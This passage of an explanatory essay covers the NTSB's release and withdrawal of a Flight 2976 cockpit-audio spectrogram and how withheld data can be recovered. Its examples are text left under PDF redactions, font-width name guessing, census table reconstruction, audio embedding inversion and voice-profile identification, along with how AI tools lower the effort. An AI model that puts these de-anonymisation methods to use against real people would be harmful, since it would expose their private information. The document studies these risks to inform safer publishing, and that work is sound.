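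Scott Manley told NPR that he understood why the NTSB withholds cockpit recordings, but his impression that the crew sounded calm and professional complicates the argument that withholding them protects dignity. If hearing these pilots improved their reputation, secrecy had left them with a worse one than they deserved, and some relatives might be glad to see it corrected.

But this argument for releasing recordings has a serious flaw, because nobody knows whether a recording reflects well on a crew until somebody has listened to it. If the NTSB released only the flattering ones, people would assume that any other crew had panicked. The agency could instead describe the crew's manner in its written report. The 1967 accounts of the Apollo tape conveyed tone in words alone, though the judges still found them chilling to read more than twenty years later.

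In May 2026, the crew's voices became public through an exhibit that the NTSB itself had published. The debate over 25-hour recorders had largely missed this risk to working pilots. The unions had asked for protection from airlines, police and foreign prosecutors, but ALPA trusted the NTSB enough to propose that it keep every recording indefinitely.

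## What the open docket is for

The NTSB put the Flight 2976 spectrograms online because it publishes most of its evidence that way. Anyone can read a docket without filing a FOIA request. Its rules for those requests start from a "presumption of openness". Staff may withhold a record only when the law forbids its release or when they can foresee harm to an interest that a FOIA exemption protects.

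### What a docket holds and when it opens

Most of a docket is factual. In 2016 a Boeing 737 carrying Mike Pence, then a candidate for vice-president, overran a runway in New York. The docket on the overrun included the cockpit transcript, interviews with the crew and photographs of the site, according to AVweb's *NTSB Docket on 737 Overrun Open to Public*.

A docket also contains arguments. Section 845.31 of the federal transport regulations, as revised in the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Transportation* (2015), requires the agency to include the parties' proposed findings, any later petition to change the report, the other parties' comments and the Board's rulings. Staff leave out records they consider not directly pertinent.

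The regulations are inconsistent about timing. Section 801.30 refers to the end of the investigation, but under section 845.31 the NTSB sets up the docket "following the accident" and adds material as it becomes available. An earlier version, the NTSB's *49 C.F.R. Subpart D*, called for "all factual information" and a docket "as soon as practicable". The current text omits both phrases, so staff have more freedom over what to publish and when.

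In practice, the NTSB releases the factual reports on the first day of a hearing, if there is one. According to the agency's archived *DATA & INFORMATION* page, the usual wait was about six months after the accident. The Flight 2976 docket opened after six and a half months.

Under the earlier rule, people read dockets at the NTSB's office in Washington or paid for copies. On 1 June 2009, the agency began posting all new dockets on its website. *NTSB Expands Release of Accident Public Dockets* (2009), in the trade publication Aviation International News, described the change as part of a plan to improve the agency's handling of FOIA. The agency did not automatically post older dockets, and according to its *Aviation Information Resources* page, readers should request any they cannot find. Online posting meant that millions of people could view a technical chart, including people with the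 software to process it.

### Who reads it

The NTSB makes the airline, the manufacturer and the unions parties to the investigation and uses their experts, so they usually see much of the evidence before the docket opens. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*, a guide for companies involved in a crash, prohibits parties from releasing investigative information themselves and bars their lawyers and press officers from the nightly progress meetings. Victims' families are not on its list of usual parties. For them and for journalists, the docket is often the first chance to examine the evidence in detail.

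People suing over a crash depend on the docket more than on the final report. As AVweb explains, the final report is not admissible in air accident lawsuits, but lawyers can use the factual material in court. Other airlines with the same aircraft can check the docket for faults that might affect their own fleets. Researchers can compare accidents using the underlying measurements, and reporters can follow disputes between the parties, as the Associated Press did with UPS's submission about Boeing in July.

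### Checking, learning and trust

These readers want different things from a docket. Some want to check the agency's reasoning. When the NTSB proposed its 2015 rules, it said that dockets contain the information supporting the statements in its reports (Federal Register, 2015). If the NTSB attributes an accident to a worn bearing, a reader should be able to find the laboratory's measurements of the bearing in the docket.

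Others want safety lessons. When a docket opens during an investigation, a mechanic can learn of a problem with a part a year before the final report. But the NTSB can issue a safety recommendation at any time, and a clear one will reach more mechanics than an exhibit in a file of thousands of pages.

A third purpose is public trust. People who never open a docket can still take comfort from knowing that a hostile expert could examine it.

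When the NTSB announced the docket closure on X, one reply asked what purpose publishing the sound images had served. The best answer is that they let others check the investigators' measurements. Another engineer can use the spectrogram behind a reported engine speed to repeat the measurement, while a pilot or mechanic who wants to learn from the accident needs only the speed. The image helps public trust mainly because specialists can test it.

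The ringing was still unexplained in the Flight 2976 exhibit, so outsiders had no conclusion to check. They could only suggest explanations, and no one is known to have publicly identified the sound.

### What the American 587 study measured

Investigators can often use cockpit sounds to measure speeds, detect system failures and time events, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* page. Sound can also help rule out a cause, as it did after American Airlines Flight 587 crashed at Belle Harbor, New York, on 12 November 2001. The Airbus A300's tail fin came off soon after take-off, and the crash killed 265 people.

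One possible explanation was flutter, a vibration that can grow until it breaks a structure. The NTSB's *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (2002) looked for it in the cockpit recording. The group included people from Airbus, American Airlines, the pilots' union and the French investigation agency, the BEA.

A large airliner naturally vibrates at about 5 to 15 hertz, too low for the recorder, which was designed for sounds from 200 to over 5,000 hertz. The group used wind noise instead. Air rushing past an aircraft makes a steady hiss across a wide range of frequencies. If the airframe shakes ten times a second, the hiss should get louder and softer ten times a second, and the recorder can capture that change even though it cannot pick up the shaking directly.

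The investigators therefore measured changes in the loudness of the background noise above about 2,000 hertz. They chose that range to keep voices and other cockpit sounds from affecting the measurement. The published chart plots one quantity, the vibration frequency, against time. That frequency stayed between about 6 and 12 hertz from the time the crew had retracted the landing gear and flaps until the recording ended.

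Somebody then suggested another test to the NTSB. The group filtered out everything above 100 hertz and made spectrograms of what remained. A 15-hertz vibration also produces weaker sounds at multiples such as 30, 45 and 60 hertz, and some of those might have been strong enough to record.

Neither test found unusual vibration before the rattling and thumping that the transcript records at 9:15:52.9. The group attributed those noises to objects moving in the cockpit as the aircraft met another aircraft's wake. It found no sound it could link to the loss of the rudder or tail fin. In 2004 the NTSB concluded that the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs had overloaded the fin.

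The wind-noise result is much better evidence against flutter than the lack of flutter in the filtered spectrograms. The wind-noise method detected ordinary vibration throughout the period, so it would probably have shown a large change. The spectrograms had little energy below about 30 hertz, where the main vibration would be, and loud noises made them unusable near the end.

Readers can make that judgement from the published study by checking whether the plotted points rise before 9:15:52.9, or whether the smooth trend line obscures a jump. A careful reader might also notice that the text describes the two sets of charts as covering about the same period, although the wind-noise chart's axis spans 110 seconds and the filtered spectrograms cover the last 50.

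Nobody outside the agency can check whether the investigators measured the hiss correctly, because that would require the audio, and the chart contains only their results. A full spectrogram would let outsiders repeat more of the work, but the same extra detail can also let people recover speech.

The spectrograms in the 2002 study posed little risk of that. They showed only frequencies below 100 hertz, which might include the lowest part of a deep voice but not the higher frequencies that distinguish one word from another. The study also included the waveforms of three recorder channels for the last few minutes, with comments from the transcript underneath. If such a chart fits 20 seconds into 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 20 milliseconds, in which a voice at 120 hertz completes more than two cycles. The chart would show when the cockpit was loud but not the shape of the sound wave. A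 waveform stretched over many more pixels could show that shape.

### Whether outsiders have corrected a finding

If the docket is mainly for checking the NTSB's work, there should be cases in which a reader found a mistake and the NTSB corrected it. There is no known documented case of someone unconnected to an investigation using docket material to change its finding. The closest examples involve companies, governments and people with other evidence.

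In 2018 a Cessna business jet crashed after rolling to the left. It had active winglets, movable devices near the wingtips, made by Tamarack Aerospace. In 2021 the NTSB found that the winglet system had malfunctioned, and Tamarack petitioned the agency to reconsider. In February 2024 the NTSB changed the probable cause to a roll that began "for reasons that could not be determined" (AIN, 2024). AOPA, the association of American aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the NTSB as accepting that the evidence did not sufficiently show that the winglet system was to blame.

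That was a major correction, but Tamarack could probably have made much of its case without a public docket. Unlike an ordinary reader, it had belonged to the investigation's systems group, according to Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII*. It also knew its own product and had a strong commercial reason to fight.

The manufacturer ATR and the French civil aviation authority also petitioned the NTSB over the 1994 crash of an ATR 72 near Roselawn, Indiana. The NTSB conceded that its report had falsely suggested the petitioners knew the precise icing conditions that would lead to such an accident, but it kept its criticism of their response to earlier incidents (AIN, 2008).

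A private citizen persuaded the agency to re-examine a 1967 collision between a Piedmont Airlines 727 and a small Cessna. AVweb's *NTSB Finding Reassessed* says the petition alleged mistakes by the airline crew and controllers, and pointed to a cockpit fire that the original report had omitted. But reopening a case does not necessarily correct it. An article on the legal site JD Supra mentions other late petitions, including ones on the 1959 crash that killed Buddy Holly and on TWA Flight 800, neither of which changed the official cause.

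The formal route for challenging the NTSB's findings is narrow, so the shortage of successful challenges by outsiders doesn't show that the docket is useless. Under the NTSB's rules, only a party or someone with a direct interest can petition, and the petition must offer new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. After a 2006 crash in Indiana killed a pilot and four passengers, the pilot's father petitioned unsuccessfully and then sued. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that it could not review the NTSB's reports or its refusal to reconsider.

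Any interested person can still send in new evidence, since the NTSB never officially closes an investigation. Its *Revisions & Reconsiderations* page lists a 2007 response to a petition about a 1988 crash. Open files may also make investigators more careful, but a list of corrections wouldn't show the errors they avoided, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

### The cost of closing every docket

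The public could read the Flight 2976 docket for at most three days before access stopped, just when interest was highest. The parties to the investigation lost less, because they had worked on the evidence and were due to receive the hearing transcript directly. The closure mostly affected families, reporters and lawyers outside it, including those interested in unrelated crashes. FOIA was a poor substitute, since the NTSB tells people to look in the docket before filing a request.

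Matthew Keys was defending a sound general principle when he called the closure inappropriate. An open docket reassures even people who never read it, but less so if the agency can remove the evidence overnight without giving a date for its return. Another person who replied to the NTSB predicted that complaints about reconstructed audio would lead to all investigations being kept secret. That has not happened, but staff who fear another incident could quietly leave useful charts out of future dockets, which would be harder to notice than a website going down.

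The agency acted broadly because other material might also compromise privacy, its spokesperson told Skores. This concern was serious because thousands of people had just learned what to look for. Losing access for a week does less lasting harm to readers than the loss of privacy when strangers copy a recording, which the NTSB cannot make secret again.

That argument is a better reason to protect the other dockets than to hide the UPS one, because the Flight 2976 clips were already circulating. It also weakens with each day of closure, since staff can find many sound studies by searching for their titles, as with the American 587 exhibit, although a spectrogram may also appear inside another report. Closing everything for the first day or two was reasonable. But keeping unrelated files offline for longer needed a fuller explanation than the NTSB gave, especially since only 41 dockets still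 needed review by the time of the Michigan Public story.

### Countries with less open files

Most countries have never had an open docket. The international standards for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, states are not to release the audio of cockpit recordings to the public. The use of transcripts and witness statements outside an investigation is also restricted, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. A final report may include parts of the transcripts and statements only if they are relevant to its analysis.

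An American docket goes well beyond this by publishing crew interviews and a separate transcript. The United States has formally notified ICAO of a difference, explaining that US law requires public reporting of the facts of every civil aviation accident and that US courts can order disclosure without weighing the effect on other investigations.

Canada's law is closer to Annex 13 than American law is, and more explicit about derived material. Its definition of a protected on-board recording includes a transcript or "substantial summary" of the recording. A full spectrogram might fit that description better than it fits the American phrase "any part". The Transportation Safety Board of Canada can use a recording in its reports if it is relevant to the causes of an accident, but the Board does not post a docket of the underlying evidence.

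Britain and France work under similar rules because Britain kept the European Union's regulation on air accident investigation when it left the bloc. Both countries protect recordings and transcripts, and their investigators publish reports instead of open files, but those reports can still contain a good deal. For example, France's BEA included a cockpit transcript with its final report on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

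There is no good evidence that agencies without an American-style docket investigate worse. The BEA explained the Air France crash in detail without one, and the NTSB's open files did not prevent the errors in the Roselawn and Tamarack reports. A fair comparison would need similar accidents and an independent way to tell which findings were right, and investigators rarely have either.

Agencies that keep their records closed can also check their work by sharing drafts privately. Boeing urged the NTSB to share draft reports with all parties, which it said was ICAO's practice, and argued that not doing so can harm the reports' quality. The NTSB acknowledged that its practice differs but declined to write a change into its regulations. Expert companies and governments may catch more technical errors in a draft than the public catches in a docket. But they also have interests to protect, and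 families cannot see what these reviewers persuaded an agency to remove. The stronger argument for openness is therefore that it lets people outside the private review judge the work.

The difference matters to Americans when an American-built aircraft crashes abroad. The NTSB may take part in the investigation, but its guide says only the investigating country may release information on the findings. The fake reports on Air India Flight 171 spread in that kind of information gap. An open docket makes such fakes easier to refute, though it didn't stop confused accounts of the Flight 2976 clips.

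### The Miami briefings

The NTSB continued to share recorder information after the closure. On 6 September 2026, an Amazon Air cargo plane from Puerto Rico overran a runway at Miami and hit a van, killing five people. Two days later, Jennifer Homendy told reporters that investigators had recovered two hours of good-quality cockpit audio and 55 hours of flight data, according to ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026).

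The investigator Chihoon Shin said the flight data showed the throttles increasing several seconds before the recording ended, which was consistent with an attempt to abandon the landing. A few seconds later, somebody reapplied the brakes. There was no sign that the crew had deployed the speed brakes or thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft on the runway.

Homendy said the agency expected to release a readout of the voice recorder the next day, after interviewing the two pilots, who had survived. Interviewing them first would keep the readout from influencing their accounts.

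Early briefings like these are normal NTSB practice, so they are not evidence of a new policy on sound images. They can harm the reputations of living crews. By 9 September, Rose (2026) was reporting in *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash* that new details raised questions about the pilots' actions, long before the agency could say what had caused the crash. Briefings can give the public prompt facts and warn other operators, but until the docket opens, the public has to trust the investigators' reading of the recorders.

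## How published data can give back what was withheld

The NTSB withheld the sound of Flight 2976 and published a picture computed from it. Other agencies cover a name with a black box, delete a passage or replace people's answers with totals. These methods can fail in four ways:

- Hidden content is still in the published file. A reader only has to get past whatever covers it.
- Implied content has gone from the file, but traces around the gap narrow down what it was. A reader needs a list of possibilities to test against those traces.
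- A reversible transformation turns the content into something else, such as a chart, that keeps enough information for a reader to calculate the content back, wholly or roughly.
- The mosaic effect occurs when no single release gives the content away but several together do. A reader has to compare or combine them.

The transformation that produced the Flight 2976 spectrogram was reversible. To reconstruct the audio, people needed only the image and a standard method for estimating the missing phase, not a list of phrases the crew might have used or a second document to combine with the exhibit.

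### Text left under black boxes

A PDF stores text separately from the shapes on top of it. If someone draws a black rectangle over a name, the name stays in the file, and a reader can copy the covered area and paste the name into another document.

In December 2025, social media users accused the US Justice Department of making this mistake in the files on financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that Congress had ordered it to release. The Washington Times (2025) described a video in which someone pasted blacked-out text from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate.

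The technique worked, but many people blamed the wrong files. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a small random sample of the 4,085 PDFs the department had released on 19 December, ran automated checks on the whole set, and concluded that the department had redacted the files correctly. He traced several of the reports to court exhibits the department had published earlier, including one from a case against JPMorgan Chase. In those exhibits, the boxes did cover live text.

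The mistake is uncommon but affects many people. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) used a program to search about ten million US court documents for boxes with text underneath, and found 6,541 names in 710 documents. They also tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left all the text in place, a fault the developers have since fixed.

### Gaps that narrow down a name

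Bland and colleagues also studied redactions that had actually removed the text. Letters in most fonts have different widths. In Times New Roman, an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "i". Many redaction tools leave a gap exactly as wide as the deleted text so that the rest of the line doesn't move. Anyone with a list of possible names can therefore set each one in the same font and rule out those that don't fit the gap. Some words can't be told apart this way because they are equally wide, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral".

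PDFs saved from Microsoft Word can reveal more. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from the font's, and Word corrects the difference by shifting some letters by amounts too small to see. The difference builds up from left to right, so the shifts in the visible letters after a name depend partly on the letters in the name. Those shifts can remain in the file if someone redacts the name after saving the PDF.

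The researchers measured the leak in bits. Each bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so 13 bits would single out one person among about 8,000. Because some American surnames are much more common than others, identifying one takes 13.1 bits on average. In simulated redactions, an attacker who always chose the most common surname that fitted would have had these results:

| Document | Bits leaked | Correct guesses |
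|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, width only | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

A typewriter-style font such as Courier leaked only 2.7 bits, because it reveals just the number of letters.

Real documents were harder. The researchers tested 711 redacted names in a collection of FOIA releases. In 382 cases nothing on their list fitted, often because the document gave the name in a form the list did not include. Across the collection, the method left 2,435 candidates on average and a single name in only three cases. It did better with nine deleted nationality words in a historical archive, where the list of candidates had just 509 entries. In five cases, only one entry fitted.

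Bland and colleagues therefore describe the method as ruling out candidates, not discovering the text. If the right name is missing from the list, a wrong one may still fit.

### Releases that undo one another

The Epstein files also contain a simple example of the mosaic effect. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle spent months examining them with audio specialists from the Fraunhofer research organisation. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes two copies of the same tip-line call in one dataset. A bleep covers the caller's phone number in one copy, but the caller's full name and direct contact details are audible in the other.

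Later corrections can also point to what an agency wants to hide. DW compared files that volunteers had saved soon after the January 2026 release with those on the department's website about two weeks later. More than 500,000 files had disappeared. Others had the same name but different contents, in some cases because the department had redacted them further. Anyone with both versions of such a file can see what the department removed.

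### Totals that fix one person's answer

Statistics can also reveal withheld information, even when they contain no individual records. Suppose an office asks its four employees whether they have had a certain illness and publishes only totals. Ana and Ben are the legal team, Ben and Cal work part-time, and Ana, Cal and Dee are over fifty. The office reports one "yes" in each of these three groups.

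No single total reveals anyone's answer, but the three together reveal all four, because each answer can only be yes or no. If exactly one of Ana and Ben said yes, and exactly one of Ben and Cal did, then Ana and Cal must have given the same answer. They cannot both have said yes, because only one of the over-fifties (Ana, Cal and Dee) did. So they both said no, which means that Ben and Dee said yes.

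If each total might be one too high or too low, that reasoning fails. Even four "no" answers would fit. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large such errors must be to protect people. Let $d_i$ be 1 if person $i$ said yes and 0 otherwise. For any group $S$, the publisher releases a total $a(S)$ that is never wrong by more than $E$:

$$\left|a(S)-\sum_{i\in S} d_i\right|\le E$$

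Suppose the publisher does this for every possible group, and an attacker finds any list of answers that fits all the totals to within $E$. That list is wrong about at most $4E$ people. To see why, take the group of people the list marks "yes" who really said no. Their true total is zero, while the list's total is the size of the group. The published total is within $E$ of both, so the group has at most $2E$ members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most $2E$ people "no". With 1,000 people and errors of up to ten, the attacker gets at least 960 answers right.

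Nobody could publish a total for every group, since 1,000 people form $2^{1000}$ groups. Dinur and Nissim therefore also proved that, if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people, a computer can recover nearly all the answers from about $n(\log_2 n)^2$ totals for randomly chosen groups. For 1,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32 and the formula gives roughly 100,000 totals. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows. The theorem means that a publisher cannot release many accurate totals about the same people and still keep their answers secret.

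The attacker in this model knows who belongs to each group, which is often untrue in practice. Later researchers extended the attack to ordinary tables, but according to *Anonymization*, a survey of the field, they assumed that the attacker already had all but one answer in each person's record. *Anonymization* identifies only one documented success against real statistics that the publisher had chosen in advance, the US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables.

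### The 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. To protect people, it first swapped some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the swapped file of 308,745,538 individual records secret. Its rules allowed it to release only a 10 per cent sample of the records, identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published block-level tables computed from the whole file because it assumed that totals were safer to release than individual records.

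Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). Many of them worked for the Bureau or had previously. They used 34 sets of tables on sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity, with about 16 independent totals for every person counted. For each block, software searched for a list of residents that matched every total.

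The researchers then calculated how much any other matching list could differ from theirs. If no different list was possible, theirs had to match the secret file exactly, with ages sorted into 38 groups. This was true of 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider could run the same check using only public data. Without two of the table sets, the number fell to 82.9 million, so those two releases made another 14.3 million records certain.

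Much of this takes only subtraction. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, worked through the tables for a Manhattan block with 50 women aged 22 to 24:

1. Forty-four of the women are white, and 43 are white and not Hispanic. One is therefore white and Hispanic.
2. Five are Asian. Another table shows no Hispanic Asians anywhere on the block, so none of the five is Hispanic.
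3. Two of the 50 women are Hispanic. One is the white woman from step 1, so the other must be the only woman left, whose race the tables give as "other".

None of these tables gives that last woman's race and ethnicity together. Muralidhar and Ruggles estimate that similar arithmetic works for over 90 per cent of the population.

The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker has to combine them with information that includes names. In one Alabama block with 16 residents, the only man aged 67 to 69 is white. Someone who knows that man's name, address, sex and age can find his record and learn his race.

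### Whether the census attack exposed anyone

Abowd and colleagues tried to attach names nationwide. They first used commercial marketing data from around 2010, then used names, sexes and ages from the census itself to imitate a better-informed attacker. They counted a match as correct if the original, unswapped census had the named person on that block with the same sex, age, race and ethnicity. For comparison, they assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block.

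| Source of the names | Correct with reconstructed records | Correct with the block's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Census data | 77.9% | 76.6% |

With commercial data, the attack did worse than this simple guess, and with census data it did only slightly better. Critics had already raised the problem. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) simulated blocks filled with random people and estimated that 40.9 per cent of random records would match somebody on the block in age, sex, race and ethnicity, compared with the 46.48 per cent the Bureau had reported for an earlier reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls guessing the majority race a "simple inference non-attack", because census data is supposed to show what most people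 in an area are like.

Abowd and colleagues replied that averages hide the people most at risk. On a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" for everyone is wrong only for the Asian resident. The reconstruction can give the right answer for that person if nobody else on the block has the same sex and age. It was right about 95 per cent of the time for 3.4 million such people on exactly reconstructed blocks. An attacker could learn these people's race from the tables only because they had filled in the form.

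This reply largely defeats the argument from chance. Random guesses of age and sex were right in only 2.6 per cent of cases on blocks with fewer than ten people, by Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures, while the Bureau's early reconstruction matched age, sex, race and ethnicity in about 20 per cent.

Muralidhar and Ruggles also object that the test is circular. Suppose ten women on a block have the same age group, race and ethnicity. The Bureau could assign ten names from the commercial data to their records at random. It would then find the same names in the census and count all ten as confirmed, although the reconstruction had not shown which record belonged to which woman.

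The objection is valid against any claim that the attack reveals people's identities, but it is weak for the 3.4 million, because the attacker already knows who they are and learns their race. Ten identical women would not be in that group, since each member is the only person of their sex and age on their block.

It is less clear how much harm this could do. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Even *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), which supports the Bureau's change of method, says that reconstruction alone is not disclosure. Ruggles and Van Riper add that age and race are often available from public sources such as voter registration records.

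Abowd and colleagues answer that other tables could reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. Muralidhar and Ruggles say that the Bureau has never published a reconstruction of family relationships, and that the tables on that subject may allow many solutions. The experiment therefore shows a loss of confidentiality about race for some people, but not yet about more private matters.

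For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random errors to its detailed counts. In 2026 the Bureau's parent agency, the Commerce Department, banned both that method and swapping, according to Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). If the Bureau published tables as detailed as those of 2010 without either protection, an exact reconstruction would recover people's real answers instead of swapped ones. The Bureau could avoid this by publishing much less detail.

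### How much sound survives in an AI model's codes

An AI model can compute numbers from a recording, called embeddings, that software uses to compare or classify sounds. Depending on the model, someone may be able to turn these numbers back into audio, even if an agency thinks they are safer to share than the audio or a chart.

In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) tested four models on five-second clips of music with the vocals removed. They trained a generative model to rebuild the clips from each type of embedding. They compared each result with 26,367 original clips and checked whether the closest match was the right one.

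| Embedding | Numbers per clip | Right clip ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, whole clip at once | 512 | 0.6% |
| VGGish | 768–896 | 0.4% |
| CLAP, second by second | 2,560 | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | 12,000–13,000 | 9.4% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept separate | 86,000–91,000 | 35.2% |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% |

Chance would give about 0.004 per cent, so even VGGish kept some trace of the particular recording. More numbers usually meant a better reconstruction, but the larger ConvNeXt embedding did much worse than EnCodec's even though it has almost as many numbers. This is probably because ConvNeXt was trained to label sounds, while EnCodec was trained to reproduce them. The sound that EnCodec's own decoder rebuilt from its codes led to the right clip every time.

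A poor result doesn't prove that an embedding is safe, since a better decoder might recover more. The reconstructions also kept a clip's general character even when they lost its details. Music-tagging software gave the VGGish reconstructions, on average, about seven of the same top ten tags as the originals. The experiment doesn't show how well speech would survive, because the researchers removed the singing and included no spoken recordings.

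### Identifying a speaker from a profile

Even when software disguises a voice, the speech may still suggest the speaker's age, accent or job. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, tested whether such clues could identify people. They used recordings of 72 celebrities and four attributes: gender, age group, accent and profession. Of the speakers, 38.9 per cent had a combination of true attributes that nobody else in the group shared.

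For the attack, the researchers trained classifiers to estimate the four attributes from a single utterance. They then looked for known speakers with the same estimated profile and picked one at random if several matched. With undisguised speech, the reported success rate was 33 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for a random choice among 72 people. The classifiers made many mistakes, particularly about profession, but they often made the same mistake about a speaker's other recordings, so the profiles still matched.

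The results for disguised speech are harder to accept. With one disguising method, the attack reportedly identified 38 per cent of speakers from their true profiles. A correct identification requires all four estimates to be right, yet the classifier got profession right only 26 per cent of the time. Both figures could be correct if the success rate excluded speakers whose profile matched nobody, but then the 33 per cent figure may also be too high.

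Crash investigators' recordings are a poor target for this attack, since a cockpit has only a few possible speakers and the transcript usually shows who said what. A tip line is more vulnerable because bleeping out a caller's name and number leaves the voice. An employer with recordings of a few dozen staff might need only a rough profile to identify the caller, though the same profile would fit thousands of people in a whole city.

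### What AI changes

Most of these failures do not depend on AI. Copying text from under a redaction box takes no special skill. Muralidhar and Ruggles showed that subtraction was enough to reconstruct most people's census records, although Census officials said that technological progress had made the reconstruction possible. An algorithm from 1984 could have done the reconstruction in the NTSB case, though the NTSB also pointed to technological advances.

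AI mainly reduces the effort that skilled work takes. Bland and colleagues spent several months working out how Word positions letters, after which an ordinary laptop could test 80,000 guesses a second. They also chose the candidate lists by hand and read the text around each gap to decide whether it had held a name. A coding assistant could now speed up the work on letter positions, as one did for John McElhone with the spectrogram, and a language model could do much of the reading.

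When each attack takes less work, it also becomes practical to attack more documents. Bland and colleagues tested 778 redactions whose underlying text had been properly deleted. These were a small fraction of those in their collections, because each test needed a positioning method they had worked out and a suitable list of candidates for the missing text. Someone using AI could try whole archives, including records of people too obscure to interest a specialist. Computing costs would still matter, since the researchers found it too expensive even to locate such redactions in all ten million court documents.

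The biggest change may be that language models can draw on background knowledge. The census attack needed two databases with matching columns, but a language model can start from ordinary prose. If a report mentions a job title, a town and the date of a meeting, a model with web access can suggest people who fit. Bland and colleagues found the language models of 2023 too imprecise to predict redacted words, but models have improved greatly since.

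A model's suggestion is weak evidence by itself, because the model may name a plausible person who has nothing to do with the case. The gap in the document can provide a check. Suppose a model suggests 200 employees, including the right one, and the letter positions leak 13 bits, enough to distinguish about 8,000 patterns. If names are spread evenly over those patterns, the chance that any of the 199 wrong names also fits is about 2.4 per cent. The letter positions alone might fit hundreds of names in the whole population, but combined with the model's list they would usually identify one person.

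### Why a deleted passage is different

The spectrogram in the UPS case kept an unusual amount of the original recording, so the case doesn't show that AI can recover whatever an agency withholds. The illustrative 30-second picture described earlier holds 361,500 strength values, or nearly 2.9 million bits at one byte each. Many of those bits describe engine noise or repeat what others contain, but enough remain for software to calculate what the voices sounded like. A surname deleted from a Word document leaves about 13 bits, which software can use only to test guesses.

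Those guesses work best when there are few possibilities. In the simulations, an attacker could identify a deleted country name 94 per cent of the time in a Word document set in Times New Roman, even when every country was equally likely. A deleted paragraph is much safer, because a vast number of paragraphs would fill the same space. Of 100 real redactions that Bland and colleagues sampled, 26 were phrases too long to attack. Another 17 were numbers, which the method cannot recover because digits in most fonts are equally wide.

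The UPS case is also a poor guide to the risk from published statistics. Testing that one image would have revealed the problem, but testing census tables one at a time could miss what someone could work out by combining them.

A language model can still write a convincing paragraph to fill a long gap, but that paragraph, like invented cockpit dialogue, would not be evidence of the original text. If someone posts an "unredacted" version of a correctly redacted page from the Epstein files, the missing passages must have come from another source or been invented.

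## What an agency can do before and after it publishes

The NTSB could have let outside engineers study the ringing on the Flight 2976 recording without publishing the crew's voices, because the ringing was much higher in pitch than most of the sound that makes speech intelligible. Once the full image of the recording was online, the agency could close its own files but could not recall the copies.

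### A safer chart of the ringing

The NTSB's study put the ringing at about 6,350 hertz. The ringing varied in strength until the recording ended. Investigators also noted a tone at about 2,100 hertz that they could not identify.

If a full spectrogram runs from zero to 8,000 hertz with a row every 25 hertz, it has 321 rows. An engineer who keeps only 6,250 to 6,450 hertz keeps nine of them, less than 3 per cent. Vowels have little energy that high, so the remaining speech is mostly the hiss of "s" and similar consonants, which would briefly brighten the whole strip. Someone with the transcript could match a few of those bright patches to words, but could not hear how the crew said them.

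The engineer has to make a new image from those nine rows, because cropping a picture inside a document often hides the rest without deleting it. Similarly, a black box can leave selectable text underneath.

The lower tone, at 2,100 hertz, sits among the formants that distinguish one vowel from another, so even a narrow strip around it would contain more of the speech. A list of measurements is safer than a picture for that tone. If the NTSB gave the frequency and strength of both tones ten times a second, 30 seconds would take 1,200 numbers, compared with 481,500 in the full chart. The agency could leave out the lower tone's strength whenever somebody was speaking, since a vowel might change it.

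Measurements would also let outsiders test whether the two tones have one source, which a picture of the upper strip would not. Vibrating objects often produce tones at whole-number multiples of their lowest frequency, and the upper tone may be at three times the lower one. Three times 2,100 hertz is 6,300, but a tone at 2,117 hertz would also round to 2,100, and three times that is about 6,350. If the tones have one source, the upper frequency should stay at three times the lower one even when both drift. The rounded figures are too coarse to check this, but frequencies accurate to a few hertz might be enough.

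Outsiders would still lose the chance to check that the investigator had followed the right line, and to look for a faint bang or a third tone that the agency had missed. The NTSB could partly make up for this by publishing fuller charts of the sounds it recorded on the other aircraft, provided nobody was talking privately at the time. If those sounds came from a cockpit voice recorder, the agency's lawyers would first have to decide whether the ban covers them too.

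### What each safeguard costs

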